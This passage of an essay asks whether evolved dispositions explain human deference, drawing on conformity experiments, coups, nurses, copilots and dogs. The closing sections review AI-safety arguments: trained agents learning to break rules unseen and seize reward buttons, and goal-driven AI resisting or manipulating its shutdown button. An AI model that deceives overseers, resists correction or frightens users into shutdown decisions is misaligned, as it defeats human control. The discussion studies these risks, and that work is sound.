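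In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) describes a version of the experiment that gives better evidence. The participant seemed to have arrived too late to answer aloud, so he wrote his answers down while still hearing everyone else's. If the majority mattered only as evidence, writing should have made no difference, but errors fell to 12.5%. There were only 14 participants, though, and arriving late may also have made them feel less like members of the group. All but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so they were not answering in full privacy.

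Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students in a more controlled way. Some answered aloud in front of three confederates. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights controlled by the experimenters appeared to show the answers of three other people. Each participant faced 24 trials on which the majority was wrong.

| Condition | Average number of errors in the majority's direction |
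|---|---|
| Answered aloud, face to face | 7.08 |
| Pressed a button behind a partition | 5.92 |
| Pressed a button, with theatre tickets for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Wrote an answer on an erasable pad, then pressed a button | 3.90 |
| Wrote an answer on a sheet to sign and hand in, then pressed a button | 1.38 |

Offering theatre tickets as a group prize doubled the errors, although each mistake made the group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 people offered tickets said they had felt an obligation to the others, and nobody in the equivalent condition without tickets did. Deutsch and Gerard took this as strong evidence of normative influence. However, the prize might also have made the other members' answers seem more careful, and so more reliable.

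Deutsch and Gerard found that people behind partitions still made far more errors than people who judged alone. They concluded that participants were treating the other answers as information, though many participants had not realised that their own answers were anonymous.

People also conform more when the task is harder, as they should if they use the majority as evidence. In another of Asch's experiments, participants went wrong on about 57% of trials when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch, but on only about 26% when they differed by three-quarters. Franzen and Mader describe a study by Baron and colleagues in which payment for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. Someone who wants the money should ignore an obviously mistaken group, but should rely more on other people when he can't tell for himself.

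The effect of dissenters is harder to interpret. When one confederate gave an answer even further from the truth than the majority's, participants' errors fell to 9%. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, reports that even a dissenter with visibly poor eyesight lowers conformity. Neither dissenter gave the participant useful information about the lines, but both spared him from disagreeing alone. That suggests normative influence, although a very wrong answer might also have made him trust everyone's eyesight less.

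Some results fit the normative account badly. Bond and Smith found no reliable difference in conformity between experiments in which the majority learned the participant's answers and those in which it did not. But only 14 experiments kept the answers from the majority, and these also differed from the others in many ways, so the direct comparisons by Asch and by Deutsch and Gerard deserve more weight. Franzen and Mader measured participants' desire for approval with a ten-question scale and found that overall it did not predict who conformed. The scale may be poor, or nearly everyone may want approval enough to feel the pressure, so that differences between people predict little.

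### Why natural selection might favour copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, explain how copying the majority could pay. Suppose there are two ways of preparing a food, one of them safer. People learn a little from experience, so the safer method becomes somewhat more common, with 60% using it. A newcomer who copies one person at random has a 60% chance of picking the safer method. If she looks at three people and copies what most of them do, her chance is

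0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Henrich and Boyd reserve the term "conformist transmission" for cases in which people adopt a common practice more often than its share of the population would predict.

The standard formula comes from earlier work by Boyd and Peter Richerson. Let p be the share of people who follow a practice, and let D, between 0 and 1, be the strength of conformity. In the next generation the share is

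p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

In the example with three people, D is the chance that a learner follows the majority of the three instead of copying one of them at random. If D = 0.5 and a practice's share p is 0.6, the share rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 in one generation, to 0.624. If nothing else interferes, it reaches about 0.97 after ten generations. A share of 0.5 doesn't change, and a share below that falls, for example from 0.4 to 0.376.

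The formula does not account for whether the practice is good. If most people use the dangerous method, conformity makes it more common. The anthropologist John Tooby objected that after a sudden change in the environment, the newly useful practice is rare and the outdated one is common, so conformists would keep the outdated one.

Henrich and Boyd answered with computer simulations in which the environment varied across places and over time. Individuals copied the previous generation, then checked the result against their own imperfect information about the environment. Natural selection still favoured strong conformity under a wide range of conditions, wider than the range that favoured relying heavily on copying. In the simulations, individual learning can make a new practice common enough for conformity to help it spread.

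Unlike Milgram's evolutionary argument, this one depends on benefits to the individual who copies. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) say that conformity may also strengthen competition between groups, but as a by-product rather than the reason it evolved. Like the simulation of prestige, the model shows only that selection could produce the tendency. Asch's experiments do not show that it did, because his participants could see the right answer for themselves and faced a unanimous majority, whereas the model is about people who are unsure and see a mixture of practices.

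### Children and other apes

If conformity is a human adaptation, it should appear early in children and be weaker in other apes. The psychologist Daniel Haun and his colleagues tested this in a 2014 study. Two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans each worked out a way to solve a simple problem for a treat, then watched several peers use a different method. The children switched to their peers' method about half the time, while the apes almost never did.

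A follow-up tested only children, who switched to their peers' method much more often if the peers were still there when the children took their turn. The peers' presence didn't make their method better evidence, so some of the children's conformity seems to have been social.

Chimpanzees do notice majorities. In an earlier experiment by the same team, chimpanzees who had not yet learned a method were more likely to copy an action that three others had each performed once than one that a single chimpanzee had performed three times. Giving up a method that already works in order to match others may therefore be the more distinctively human behaviour. However, two-year-olds have had time to learn that adults approve of children who join in, and captive apes have had no similar upbringing. The comparison therefore shows an early difference between the species, but not how much of it is inherited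 and how much is learned.

### Simon's docility

A conformist picks up what other people do. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, was interested in a broader readiness to learn what society teaches. He called it docility, meaning teachability rather than meekness. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), he used it to explain why people make sacrifices for strangers who will never repay them.

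Docile people learn from others which plants are poisonous, how to make tools and how to get on with their neighbours. Suppose this increases their expected number of children by d. Society can also teach them to do things that help others at their own expense, such as fighting in a war, which reduces the number by c. Everyone gains from living among helpful people, whether or not they are docile themselves, so that benefit cancels out. Docile people then leave more descendants whenever

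d − c > 0.

If docility adds 0.5 children and the sacrifices subtract 0.2, the docile person still has 0.3 more. Society can therefore "tax" docility without making it disappear, as long as the tax is smaller than the gain.

Simon argued that bounded rationality, his term for the limits on what people can know and work out, makes it hard to accept the useful lessons and reject the harmful ones. A young person cannot test every rule she hears, and many rules that look pointless turn out to be useful. If sorting them is too difficult, she does better to accept nearly all of them.

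*Simon's Selection Theory* identifies and examines a critical assumption in the argument, that social organisations know better than individuals. If a society's lessons are mostly useless or harmful, d shrinks and docility is no longer an advantage. People might also be better at spotting rules that harm them than Simon supposed. Secchi objects in *Altruism and Selfish Behavior. The Docility Model Revisited* that the model implies selfish people should die out, which they have not. The model could allow for this if d and c varied enough between times and places, but then it would predict much less.

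Of the tendencies discussed so far, docility comes closest to a general readiness to do as one is told, and it would make people willing to make real sacrifices. But it leads people to accept whatever their society teaches, so they would take orders from a manager only if someone had taught them that employees should.

### Rules that people follow unobserved

Employers often cannot watch their staff, so an employee who followed rules only to please onlookers would be unreliable. But people follow many rules even in private. Someone who steals may feel guilty about the theft itself and ashamed at the thought of how others would see her, and someone who resists the temptation may feel proud. Psychologists call a rule internalised when such feelings help to enforce it without outside reward or punishment.

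A child could acquire an internalised rule in stages. At first he stops hitting his sister because his father is angry. Later he stops because he expects his father to be angry, and in the end he feels bad about it even if nobody could find out. Deutsch and Gerard describe the last stage as an influence that people exert on themselves. People approve of themselves when they meet their own expectations and feel anxious or guilty when they fall short. Deutsch and Gerard thought the strength of these expectations depended on past experience, such as whether a child had won his parents' approval by relying on himself. Byrnes's Approval Reward would give this process an inborn starting point.

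Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with an erasable pad was a small test of such self-imposed rules. Participants who wrote their judgements on the pad knew that nobody else would see them, yet they followed the majority less often than people who had written nothing (3.90 errors against 5.92). They seem to have wanted to be true to their own judgement, though the pad also stopped them from misremembering their first impression, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who signed a sheet and handed it in followed the majority even less often, so private standards had more effect when there was an audience. Some of Asch's independent participants similarly thought they had a duty to report what they saw, even though they had come to believe that the majority was probably right.

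The economist Herbert Gintis (2004) modelled how an inborn capacity to internalise rules could evolve. In his model, a gene lets people internalise a rule that benefits those who follow it, such as keeping food clean. They follow the rule even when nobody is checking, so they benefit more reliably than people who need supervision. Gintis showed that, with plausible patterns of upbringing, a population with this gene resists invasion by people without it. Rules that demand sacrifice can then "hitchhike" on the same capacity, much as costly lessons do in Simon's theory.

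The capacity is widespread, and Gintis notes that it is reduced or missing in some people described as sociopaths. Both facts fit an inborn capacity, but neither rules out a learned one, since almost every child has carers who approve and disapprove. There is better evidence that upbringing affects how strongly people conform. Bond and Smith describe a study in which the psychologist John Berry compared the Temne, farmers in Sierra Leone who disciplined their children strictly, with the Inuit of Baffin Island, who were lenient and encouraged independence. The Temne conformed more, though Berry's later studies in Australia, New Guinea and North America gave weaker support. Conformity in America has also declined since the 1950s, and a couple of generations is far too short a time for genetic change to explain the decline.

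Conformity probably comes from both evolution and culture. People everywhere seem able to learn rules that they then enforce on themselves, and evolution may well have prepared them to do so. Their society determines most of the rules, and probably how strongly they feel about departing from the group.

### From conformity to obedience

Asch's conformity experiments had almost none of the features that define obedience. His confederates were fellow students with no authority over the participant. They gave him no orders, and Asch told them not to look straight at him or act surprised at his answers. People also describe conforming and obeying differently. Asch's participants played down how far they had followed the group, whereas most of Milgram's obedient participants said they had been following instructions.

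A conformist would need several other dispositions to be a reliable subordinate. He would have to give one person's decision more weight than his colleagues' opinions, whereas a single peer who disagreed had almost no effect on Asch's participants. He would also have to keep obeying when he was alone or when everyone around him had stopped. He would do all of this if he internalised a rule that employees should do what the manager decides and felt guilty about breaking it. But he would then have accepted the manager as a legitimate authority, and his conformity would matter mainly as one of the ways he learned the rule.

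Conformity tends to strengthen whatever behaviour is already common. Suppose 60% of a workplace follows an unpopular instruction and new recruits copy their colleagues with a conformity strength of D = 0.5 in Boyd and Richerson's model. About 62.4% of the recruits will then comply. If only 40% of staff follow the instruction, the figure for recruits is 37.6%, so conformity helps refusal to spread. Similarly, in one of Milgram's obedience experiments, most participants stopped after two fellow teachers, played by actors, refused to continue.

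Asch found that participants made a quarter as many errors when one partner answered correctly as when they faced the majority alone. If the partner joined the majority after six trials, participants yielded about as often as those who had never had an ally. If he instead left for an appointment with the dean, their errors rose less, so some of the independence he had encouraged lasted.

A society can also teach defiance as a norm. Ju/'hoansi children grow up hearing adults insult a successful hunter's meat. A docile child who learned that lesson would become an adult quick to belittle anyone who started giving orders.

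## Why stronger or abler subordinates still obey

Asch's participants were among equals, and Milgram's had good reason to think the experimenter knew more than they did. The comparison with AI concerns subordinates who could overpower their superior or make a better decision. Each disposition described so far leads to a prediction about such subordinates, and armies, hospitals, cockpits and dogs offer ways to check it.

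### What each disposition predicts

Submission to a dominant rival depends on who would win a fight, so subordinates who obeyed only because their superiors could hurt them would stop once they became the stronger side. They might take a while to notice that they had become stronger, since animals that have lost fights tend to keep yielding.

Deference to prestige should reverse when a subordinate becomes the more skilled of the two. An apprentice who overtakes her master no longer needs access to him to learn, and he may now want to learn from her. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* (Price and Van Vugt, 2014) quotes an anthropologist who wrote that an Australian Aboriginal man kept his prestige "only as long as he could validate his status by actual performance". The reversal would apply to one skill at a time. According to the same paper, the Navajo had separate leaders for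 war, peace, hunting, medicine and ceremonial song, so a man could command a raid and take instructions from someone else when he was ill.

A stronger or abler individual may still follow another because both benefit from acting together. Price and Van Vugt imagine two individuals who want to visit a waterhole and are safer as a pair. Suppose A chooses a waterhole worth 3 to B. B prefers one worth 5, but the extra danger of travelling there alone would reduce that value by 4. B gets 3 by following and 5 − 4 = 1 by leaving, so B follows even if B is stronger and the better judge of waterholes. This explains why B goes along once A has set off, but not why A should always be the one to choose.

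The wish for approval does not depend on strength or skill. A champion weightlifter may still care what his mother thinks of him, and a professor may want the good opinion of a dean who could not follow her lectures. Internalised rules should also continue to influence subordinates who are stronger than their superiors, since guilt does not depend on relative strength.

| Disposition | If the subordinate becomes stronger | If the subordinate becomes more skilled |
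|---|---|---|
| Submission to the dominant | Ends, perhaps after a delay | No change |
| Deference to prestige | No change | Reverses for that skill |
| Followership | Continues, on better terms for the follower | Continues while cooperation pays, though the leader may change |
| Conformity | Depends on what colleagues do | Weakens, because the subordinate needs others' judgement less |
| Wish for approval | Can continue | Can continue |
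| Internalised rules | Can continue | Can continue |

The desire for peers' approval can also work against a superior. An officer who wants his fellow officers to admire him will obey the president if they obey him, but may join a plot if they despise the president.

### Armies and the governments they could overthrow

In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) says the central problem of civilian control is how to have an army strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Generals also usually know more about war than ministers. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver's summary of the democratic view, that less expert civilians "are still rightfully in charge". This is a claim about who should decide, and it doesn't explain why officers accept it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wondered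 "why people with guns ever obey people without them", and thought nobody yet knew.

Stronger or abler subordinates obey most of the time, as the rarity of coups suggests. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and open effort by the military or other state elites to remove the head of government, and a success as one in which the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By 2023 the count had reached 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, or roughly one every 25 country-years. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers a wider range of events, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. Even that total would come to fewer than one event for every ten country-years.

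Coup attempts have become less common since the mid-1960s but still happen. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that on 29 August 2026 soldiers in Niger fought for several hours against forces loyal to the country's military rulers, who had themselves taken power in 2023.

These figures make armies look more deferential than they are, because an army can get its way without a coup. Military pressure forced the Argentine president's cabinet to resign in 1959, and a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. Powell and Thyne leave out both cases, the first because the president stayed in office and the second because giving advice is legal. But most soldiers in a coup are presumably obeying their own officers, so a revolt by a few colonels can involve many obedient soldiers.

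Officers have reasons not to attempt a coup even if they feel no loyalty. A plotter who fails may face prison, exile or death. As in animal contests, the odds he needs depend on the stakes. If failure is as bad as success is good, he needs better than even odds. If failure is three times as bad, he needs a chance above 75%. About half of coup attempts succeed, which suggests that plotters choose their moments, although some act out of desperation. Idi Amin, for example, seized power in Uganda in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from his command.

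An army's strength is also divided among many people who cannot safely consult one another. Suppose a coup succeeds if most officers join it, and each officer would gain 4 from joining a successful coup and lose 12 from joining a failed one. Each should then join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 0.75. If they all expect the others to join, they should all join, and the government falls. But the same officers, with the same wishes, should all stay in barracks if they expect the others to stay, even if every one of them hates the president.

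*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* develops a model of this kind in which officers also learn from the past. If a government survives an early coup attempt, they know it is relatively strong, and they may then refrain from rebelling however dissatisfied they become. An outside observer could easily mistake their obedience for deference.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh found similar behaviour in real coups, which he studied partly by interviewing officers. According to a review in Australian Outlook, he argues that plotters win by making their victory seem inevitable, for example by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that this is why plotters try to capture radio stations early. Officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fire on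 their comrades, so coups usually involve few casualties. Officers who change sides because of a broadcast were probably not obeying the president out of a deep disposition to submit to him.

A shared human disposition also can't explain why coup rates vary so much between countries. Bolivia had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 1984, while Mexico had none under its long authoritarian regime, which lasted until 2000. Military governments account for 5.6% of country-years but more than 22% of coups. In *When to expect a coup d'état*, the economists Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt tested 66 proposed causes on data from 164 countries. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were among the few that held up. Earlier coups may matter because officers learn from them that a coup can work, or because whatever caused them is still there.

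Norms are harder to measure, but they probably matter in countries where officers hardly ever consider a coup. *Right or Wrong* (Feaver, 2025) reviews thirty years of relations between American politicians and generals and stresses the importance of norms. An American general who disagrees with the president would struggle to find a single colonel willing to discuss a coup. That fits the coordination account, since nobody expects anyone else to join, but it also fits the idea that officers have internalised a norm.

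### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

A nurse who has read a drug's label may be better placed than a doctor to judge one particular order, even though doctors usually know more medicine. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested nurses in that position in 1966, in a study that Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

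In one experiment, 22 nurses received telephone orders to give a drug at more than the label's maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such orders by telephone. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it. The pills were sugar, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before anyone swallowed one. When the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and nursing students elsewhere, 31 said they would refuse.

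The interviews afterwards make the nurses' obedience look less like deference. About half of the 21 had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they were not overriding their own judgement. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They were trusting his expertise, as prestige theory would predict, but their only evidence of it was his title. The nurses also said that telephone orders were common and that doctors became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused one.

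In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose. The difference from Hofling's result is far too large to be chance, and it is what one would expect if subordinates defer less to skill as their own knowledge grows. But Rank and Jacobson changed the drug, the doctor and the chance to consult colleagues all at once, so their study cannot show which of these mattered.

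The second study is also weak evidence against the wish for approval being the main cause. The nurses presumably cared more about the opinion of a doctor they knew than a stranger's, yet most of them refused him. But they may have cared even more about the opinion of the colleagues they consulted.

Later simulations gave results in between. Delaloye and colleagues had an actor playing a senior doctor give an incorrect drug order to 48 teams resuscitating a simulated child, and 24 followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when members challenged one another less. In a 2022 study by Violato and colleagues, 59 students watched an apparent senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin, and 38 challenged him directly. The students did not know more than the doctor overall, but they could see that his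 attempts were not working.

### Copilots who let a mistake stand

A copilot can see the same instruments as the captain and can take over the controls. In January 1982, the copilot of Air Florida Flight 90 remarked more than once during take-off from Washington that an engine reading looked wrong. The captain told him it was fine, and the copilot, who was flying the aircraft, continued the take-off. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

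The US National Transportation Safety Board later reviewed 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, it found that crew members had not adequately monitored or challenged one another's errors. The figure is weak evidence of how often copilots stay silent, because the Board looked only at accidents, and there is usually no accident when a copilot speaks up and the captain corrects the mistake.

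Simulator experiments give a better idea of how often copilots fail to take over from a captain. In one published in 1971, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach to landing. In about a quarter of the simulated flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the copilot did not take over in time. Some of those copilots may have been deferring to the captain, and others may not have realised what was wrong.

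Captains tend to have more experience, so a copilot can reasonably doubt his own reading of an instrument. He may also be tactful to protect his career. Airlines began training crews to question one another around 1980, and copilots now learn to state a concern, repeat it and take the controls if necessary. Earlier copilots therefore stayed silent at least partly because of what airlines had taught them to expect of a captain.

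### Large dogs and small owners

A mastiff could badly injure its owner, but most mastiffs let a child lead them. This would be hard to explain if dogs submitted only to those who could beat them. Experience may explain some of it, since the owner was bigger than the dog when it was a puppy and still controls its food and when it goes out. Wolves, the dog's closest living relatives, are a useful comparison because researchers can raise both by hand.

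In 2015 the animal behaviour researcher Monique Udell gave pet dogs, shelter dogs and wolves accustomed to people a box of food that they could open with some effort. The wolves succeeded about 80% of the time and the dogs about 5%, whether they were alone or with a familiar person nearby. When the person encouraged them, the dogs tried harder but did only moderately better. Dogs seem to rely on people to solve problems, but giving up when nobody is there is not quite deference.

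Friederike Range and her colleagues at the Wolf Science Center in Austria raise dogs and wolves the same way and keep both in packs. When they offered food to pairs of pack-mates, low-ranking wolves challenged their higher-ranking partners, while low-ranking dogs mostly gave way. In a later experiment, an animal and a person had to pull on a rope together to get food. Both species did well, but the wolves tended to act first and the dogs tended to wait for the person. The team suggests that domestication favoured animals that yielded to people and followed their lead.

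Since the animals had similar upbringings, the difference between them is probably inherited. The study covered only a few packs, so individual personalities could have affected the results. Still, of all the cases here, the dog is the best evidence that a subordinate can keep an inherited readiness to defer after becoming the stronger party. Dogs acquired this readiness because for thousands of years people fed and bred the ones that suited them and drove off or killed the ones that bit. Nobody has bred human employees for obedience in this way.

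### Pay, shared aims and legitimacy

People often obey without any disposition to submit, because refusing would leave them worse off. Suppose an engineer thinks her manager has chosen the worse of two designs, and that going along with it means a loss of 2 units to her in wasted effort and irritation. If refusing carries a 10% chance of losing a job worth 50 units to her, her expected loss from refusing is 5, so she builds the design. Her skill matters little here unless she is so hard to replace that the manager is afraid to dismiss her, which lowers the 10% and lets her argue.

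Incentives do not always favour obedience, however. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses' main concern when carrying out doctors' orders was the threat of legal action and damage to their standing at work. This led them to check orders in pairs, document what they had done and sometimes hide mistakes. A nurse who fears a lawsuit has a reason to refuse a dangerous dose, even if refusing would anger the doctor.

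*Nurses and subordination* reports interviews with fifteen former mental nurses, aged 63 to 98, who had given patients aversion therapy to change their sexuality. Most described their job as carrying out orders without question. One recalled not asking why, because the reasons were for the doctor to know. That sounds like Milgram's agentic state. But the same nurse first stressed how much power doctors and matrons had then, and people looking back on treatments now seen as cruel have a motive to place the responsibility elsewhere.

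Shared aims remove much of the need for deference. A general and a defence minister both want to win the war, and a nurse and a doctor both want the patient to recover. Their disagreements are usually about means, and a subordinate can often accept losing such an argument, like the individual who walks to the second-best waterhole to have company. The theory of engaged followership makes a stronger claim of this type, that Milgram's participants identified with the experimenter's cause.

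Belief in legitimate authority is the most serious rival explanation, because it can account for obedience that is costly and unobserved. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and about half of them again a year later, about whether they obeyed everyday laws such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate said they broke these laws less often, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their own moral views mattered even more, and fear of punishment mattered little. They judged the authorities more by whether their procedures were fair than by whether the outcome had favoured them.

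Tyler relied on participants' own reports of their conduct, mostly minor offences, and someone who admires the police may be reluctant to admit to speeding. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in 2017 that researchers had not yet shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law more. Leonard Bickman avoided the problem of self-report in a 1974 experiment, which found that people in the street obeyed a man in a guard's uniform more than one in ordinary clothes, whether or not the guard stayed to watch. The uniform indicated the man's role but gave no evidence that he was abler than they were.

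Legitimacy can lead a stronger or cleverer subordinate to obey because it belongs to the office rather than the person holding it. An officer who believes that voters are entitled to choose the president has the same reason to obey a foolish president as a wise one, and commanding tanks does not weaken that reason.

### Whether any study separates the causes

Researchers have separated some of these explanations from one another, but not from evolved tendencies. Tyler's statistics distinguish the effect of legitimacy from that of fear of punishment, but they can't show whether people feel bound by legitimate rules because they inherited a readiness to do so or because their parents and schools taught them. Hofling tested only one condition, and Rank and Jacobson changed several at once, so neither study can show why the nurses obeyed or refused. The coup data can't isolate the effect of how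 officers think, because the countries also differ in wealth, history and institutions.

The dog and wolf experiments come closest to isolating inherited deference, because they compare animals of different descent raised in roughly the same way. There is no human equivalent. A good study would need subordinates who knew they were abler than the person in charge, with nothing to gain or lose by obeying and no shared belief that this person was entitled to give orders. If they still deferred, the study would have to find the same deference in young children and in societies that raise children very differently. Nobody seems to have tried this, and suitable societies would be hard to find because almost all of them teach children to obey their elders.

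### How much "partly" can mean

The second premise of the argument about AI is that able subordinates defer partly because of evolved dispositions. If every evolved motive counted, the premise would be trivially true, because wages motivate people who need food and prison deters people who dislike confinement. To support the argument, the premise must refer to dispositions to defer as such.

The premise that humans evolved to defer to authority goes beyond the evidence if it means that evolved tendencies explain most obedience. Submission and prestige are the tendencies with the best evidence in animals and people, but they wrongly predict that abler subordinates will stop obeying or become the ones others obey. Obedience also varies greatly with the arrangements, from 21 of 22 nurses to 2 of 18, and between Bolivia and Mexico, although human nature was much the same in all these places.

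Something that is the same everywhere can still be necessary, as oxygen is for fire even though it doesn't explain why some buildings burn down and others don't. The wish for approval and the capacity to internalise rules might be necessary for deference in the same way. These are the tendencies that could persist after a subordinate becomes stronger or abler than a superior, and it is hard to see how anyone could come to feel bound by an office without something like them. A useful test would be to study people who feel little guilt and care little about others' opinions. If they were as reliable as everyone else in jobs where nobody checks on them, then pay, law and habit would be enough to sustain obedience. If they were much less reliable, the case for an evolved contribution would be stronger, though an unusual upbringing might also explain the difference.

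Evolved dispositions probably contribute to the obedience of able subordinates, mostly by making them teachable and concerned about approval. Nobody knows how large that contribution is, and present evidence does not show that it matters more than pay, the difficulty of organising a revolt, or the belief that the leader has a right to be in charge.

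## The argument that AI lacks the drive behind human deference

The wish for approval is one of the few human tendencies that could keep a subordinate obedient after he becomes stronger or abler than his superior. Steven Byrnes makes it the centre of his case about AI in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. His argument has four steps:

1. Humans have an innate drive, Approval Reward, that responds to their own thoughts as well as to other people's reactions.
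2. The drive makes deference and openness to correction feel natural to them.
3. An agent without the drive would keep its goals and resist anyone who tried to change them.
4. Powerful AI systems will lack the drive unless somebody builds it into them.

Byrnes expects ruthless AI, but he offers the argument mainly to explain why optimists and pessimists about AI safety disagree. He thinks they do so largely because they make opposite assumptions about step 4.

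### A reward that works without an audience

Suppose a man is talking to his friend Zoe, and they are paying attention to each other. He feels good when she seems pleased and bad when she seems upset, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. Byrnes thinks the reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and the man only imagines what she would think. Byrnes guesses that this happens to most people thousands of times a day, and he attributes it to a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also helps control hunger.

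Most reward functions in AI research, which Byrnes calls "behaviourist", score an agent's outward behaviour and its results. On his account, the human reward function also responds to what a person is thinking. A cashier who considers taking money from the till can feel ashamed before she acts, even though nobody is watching.

People have preferences about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't. Byrnes thinks such wishes come mostly from Approval Reward, so the desires people are glad to have are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds. Someone whose friends and idols admire people who listen to criticism will want to listen to it too, and nothing in this process makes him cling to his present aims. The AI researcher Paul Christiano once remarked that if normal people were trying to help some creatures and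 found that the creatures disliked the help, they would try something else. Byrnes agrees, and thinks Approval Reward is the reason.

Byrnes uses the same drive to explain why people seldom pursue distant goals by whatever means would work. He thinks someone saving for a car usually already feels good about being sensible, and is perhaps telling her friends about it, rather than suffering now for a later benefit. A plan that brings no approval at any stage seems odd or sinister to most people.

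### What the robot learns from its owner

Byrnes does not expect ordinary training to produce the same result. In his example of a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button on noticing it follow the rules, there are four possibilities:

| What the robot does | What the owner believes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | It followed the rule | Yes |
| Follows the rule | Nothing, because he was not looking | No |
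| Breaks the rule secretly | It followed the rule | Yes |
| Breaks the rule | It broke the rule | No |

The reward matches what the owner believes in all four cases, but matches what the robot did in only two. A learning procedure that reinforces whatever leads to reward will therefore favour wanting to be seen following the rules. Even if the robot somehow began by caring about the rules themselves, Byrnes expects further training to remove that concern. He has the owner press the button secretly because a robot that could see the button would come to want someone to press it, and would eventually try to seize it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues more generally that reinforcement learning turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

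Parents also reward only the behaviour they notice, yet most children develop some real scruples. Byrnes would say that a child's own brain supplies the reward when the parent is out of the room. But a child might also learn the rule before learning to tell when anyone is watching, and then keep it out of habit. A robot could do the same if its owner noticed nearly everything during training, because the cases in the second and third rows of the table would hardly ever occur. The rewards would then fit both lessons equally well, so they would not determine which one the robot learned. Byrnes's conclusion is most convincing for a capable agent that goes on learning while it has chances to cheat.

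### Agents that protect their goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argue for step 3 in a different way. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces their reasoning from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that cares only about filling the world with titanium cubes. Like Byrnes's agent that wants to cure cancer, it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal or switching it off, because there will be more cubes if there are agents that want them.

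Yudkowsky and Soares call corrigibility "anti-natural" because they think it conflicts with what makes an AI capable. Solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and programmers' safeguards are also obstacles to an agent pursuing a goal. They therefore think that training a system to be both very able and very correctable is likely to damage one quality or the other.

Their institute tried to find a design that avoided the conflict, starting with a simple case. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In this case, U₁ favours following the user's instructions, U₂ favours shutting down cleanly, and pressing a button should switch the AI from U₁ to U₂. An AI that maximises U₁ will try to keep people away from the button, because switching would lead to less of what it currently wants.

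A programmer might instead give the AI a combined function, V, which equals U₁ if nobody ever presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. If q is the chance of a press, and u₁ and u₂ are the scores the AI expects in the two cases, its expected score is

(1 − q)u₁ + q·u₂.

Suppose the AI expects a score of 10 from carrying on and 6 from shutting down. If q is the probability that the button is pressed, its expected score is 10 − 4q, so it still gains by preventing a press. The programmer could rescale U₂ so that shutting down is also worth 10. The AI's expected score is then 10 whatever q is, and it has no reason to interfere with the button. But if a setback reduces the value of carrying on to 7, the expected score becomes 7 + 3q, and the AI gains by frightening the user into pressing the button.

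The institute's workshops, which included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, produced no good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that researchers have put far less effort into this problem than into string theory, so the failure is only modest evidence that no solution exists. Their colleague Max Harms draws a different lesson, arguing in an interview with Wilbin that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no other values, because any other preference could become distorted as the AI improved itself.

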